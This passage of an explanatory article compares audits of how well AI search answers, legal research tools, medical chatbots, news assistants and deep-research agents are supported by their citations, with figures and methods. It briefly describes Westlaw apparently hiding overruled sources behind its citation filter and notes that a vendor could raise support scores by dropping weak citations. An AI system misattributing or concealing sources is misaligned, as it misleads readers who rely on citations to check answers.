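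Oumi analysed only overviews whose links all pointed to a specific passage on a page, and compared the claims with those passages. A claim would count as unsupported even if the next paragraph of the page confirmed it. Oumi also didn't know what text Gemini had received. It assumed that Gemini was given the linked passages, page titles and URLs, but Google may have supplied more. Some of the "unsupported" claims may therefore have been based on passages that Google didn't show to the user.

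### Why audits of the same product disagree

Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compared each with the full text of every page its overview cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with one another on 1.4%.

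The remaining 11% may overstate the problem. The researchers didn't read linked social-media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful fact in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed by the time the software copied them. Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and disagreed with two, both of which were too generous.

Xu and colleagues found that 89% of individual claims were supported, while Oumi found 67%, but the two audits nearly agree on the share of overviews that were fully supported. That share was 41.9% in Xu's data and somewhere between 39% and 48% in Oumi's, depending on how many of the 9% of overviews that gave wrong answers were also fully supported. Much of the gap on individual claims may therefore come from how each audit divided the text. Oumi's pipeline checked support sentence by sentence, so one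 unsupported detail could fail a whole sentence that Xu and colleagues would have split into several facts.

The latest audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found even less support. In September 2026, the researchers submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, to Google. They used the public version of HallOumi to compare each cited statement with the pages linked to it. Of the 12,175 statements HallOumi could score, it classified 47.1% as supported.

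HallOumi was too strict, and the researchers corrected for this with a sample of 100 statements. People judged 67 of them supported. HallOumi agreed on 51 of those, or 76.1%, and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 33, or 9.1%. If the true share of supported statements is x, HallOumi should accept a share of:

0.761x + 0.091(1 − x)

Setting this equal to 0.471 and solving for x gives a corrected estimate of 56.7%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the estimate is based on only 100 hand-checked statements.

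Even the top of that range is far below the 94.8% that Xu and colleagues report for health searches. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder, but this can explain only a little of the gap, because their uncorrected support rate was 52.2% for the simplest questions and 46.3% for the most complex.

The size of the scored statements probably matters more. Agnoli's overviews averaged 283 words and about seven statements, so a typical statement was long enough to contain several facts. If each of three facts in a statement independently has an 89% chance of being supported, all three are supported only 70% of the time. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues required it from a page linked to that statement. Xu's health figure comes from only 74 overviews.

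A further 20.8% of statements in Agnoli's overviews made factual claims without a link. The 56.7% figure excludes these statements, and counting them as unsupported, as citation recall does, would lower it to about 40%. Overviews with no links at all were most common for high-risk questions, where readers most needed to check the answer (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions).

HealthBench includes grading criteria written by doctors, so Agnoli and colleagues could also test whether better-supported overviews were better answers. They found no relationship (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without links scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, and those with links scored 39.2%. They suggest that Gemini may answer from memory, or write first and look for links afterwards, but they couldn't test either idea without seeing what Gemini writes without search results.

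The lack of correlation does not rule out a real relationship, because the support score for any one overview is very noisy. HallOumi's labels differed from people's on 19% of statements, and the average overview had only three or four statements that it could score.

### Legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* tested three legal research products: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each product lists the documents it retrieved, so the researchers could see those as well as the answers. They registered 202 questions in advance so that they couldn't pick ones the products failed. These included bar-exam problems, points on which courts disagree and questions with false premises. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand. A second person graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed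 with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

The study counts an answer as hallucinated if it is wrong or if it cites a source that doesn't support it. The source must also be law that applies to the question, so an answer that faithfully repeats an overruled case still counts as hallucinated. The study classifies refusals, irrelevant replies and correct statements without citations as incomplete.

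| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% to 19% |

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions when answering without any documents. All three products did better, which indicates that retrieval helps here, but the results contradict the vendors' claims that it nearly eliminates hallucinations.

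Practical Law's hallucination rate is low largely because it seldom gave a complete answer. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, so it often had nothing relevant. Among complete answers, about half of Practical Law's were hallucinated, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and 21% of Lexis's.

The retrieved lists let the researchers infer likely causes, and one answer could have several:

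| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Law that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis seems to have the worst retrieval, but it hallucinated far less often than Westlaw. Poor retrieval contributed to a hallucination on about 8% of the 202 questions for Lexis, 7% for Westlaw and 6% for Practical Law. Reasoning errors contributed to one on about 5% of questions for Lexis and 20% for Westlaw. Most of the difference between Lexis and Westlaw therefore came from how the generator used the retrieved documents. Westlaw's answers also averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

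Some of the retrieval errors are what one would expect from a search based on similarity. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. In one of its reasoning errors, Westlaw attributed a defendant's position to the court, although the passage clearly identified whose position it was. The defendant, in a case about the online game *Second Life*, had announced that it would recognise players' intellectual property.

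Auditors can only infer the causes of errors, because the products list whole documents and don't show which extracts the generator received. When Lexis answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax-court deadlines, the extract may have omitted the context, or the generator may have failed to use it.

Westlaw also repeated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. The researchers suspect that it writes the text first, then adds citations and suppresses any case marked as overruled. If so, the filter hides the source of the claims that most need checking. The rates don't show how these products perform in late 2026, since the vendors have had more than two years to change the products.

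### Medical and news answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a tool that asks models medical questions, splits their answers into statements and checks each statement against the cited sources. In the first version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with doctors on 88% of these checks. The published study tested seven models on 800 questions. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but its sources did not support about 30% of its statements and did not fully support nearly half of its responses.

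Xu and colleagues appear to cite the same range as the share of *statements* from models with web access that sources didn't fully support. That would make the unsupported share in medical answers look far higher than the 30% that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-4o with search.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions. The 2,709 responses all came from free or consumer versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the responses, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

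Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate of significant sourcing problems. The EBU and BBC report that 72% of its responses had such problems, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three assistants. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the responses, the other three averaged about 17%.

The sourcing category covers missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so a news answer could have a serious sourcing problem without making an unsupported claim. According to ASIS International, the share of answers about BBC content with significant issues fell from 51% in the BBC's earlier study to 37%.

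### One answer under six rules

The rates from these audits can't be ranked, because the same answer can pass one audit and fail another. Suppose the leave assistant writes, "You may carry over up to ten days of unused leave, and you must give two weeks' notice before taking it." It links this sentence to the old passage and lists the booking passage as another source at the end.

| Audit | What it compares | Likely result |
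|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | Each sentence with its own citations | Not fully supported |
| Xu and colleagues | Each fact with every page the answer cites | 2 of 2 supported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Each statement with the pages linked to it | 0 of 1 supported |
| Oumi | The answer with a reference, and its claims with the linked text | Supported but incorrect |
| *Hallucination-Free?* | The whole answer with the rules now in force | Hallucinated |
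| EBU | The whole answer with journalists' standards of accuracy and sourcing | Inaccurate, because outdated |

An assistant that wrote only answers like this would score 100% for support in Xu's audit and 0% in Agnoli's.

The rules also differ on missing links. If the assistant correctly answered "five days" without a link, *Hallucination-Free?* would call the answer incomplete, and the EBU's journalists could record a serious sourcing problem. Agnoli and colleagues would leave the answer out of their support rate. A vendor could therefore raise its support rate by removing its weakest citations and leaving the text of its answers unchanged.

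### Deep-research agents

Deep-research agents run many searches and combine the results into a long report. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit (2025) audited several of them alongside ordinary AI search engines, using a matrix that records which listed sources support which statements. The agents could cite sources for most of what they wrote, but those sources did not support many of their statements. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. The agents' reports on debate questions were also strongly one-sided.

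Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two of them. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tasks and scoring differ, so the 94% doesn't show that agents have improved since Venkit's audit.

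Writing long reports also introduces errors unrelated to search or reading the source. In many agents, one model coordinates the work and writes the report, while others do the research and pass it their notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces faults through the stages of such a system. In one case, a researcher model correctly cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders, but the coordinating model dropped the citation when it paraphrased the note. In another, the report took figures on how central banks divide their reserves from a note citing one World Bank document, but linked to a different one.

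A developer with access to the notes can see that the retriever found the right source in the Berkshire case and that the coordinating model lost it. An outside auditor would see only an unsourced claim and might well conclude that the system had made it up.
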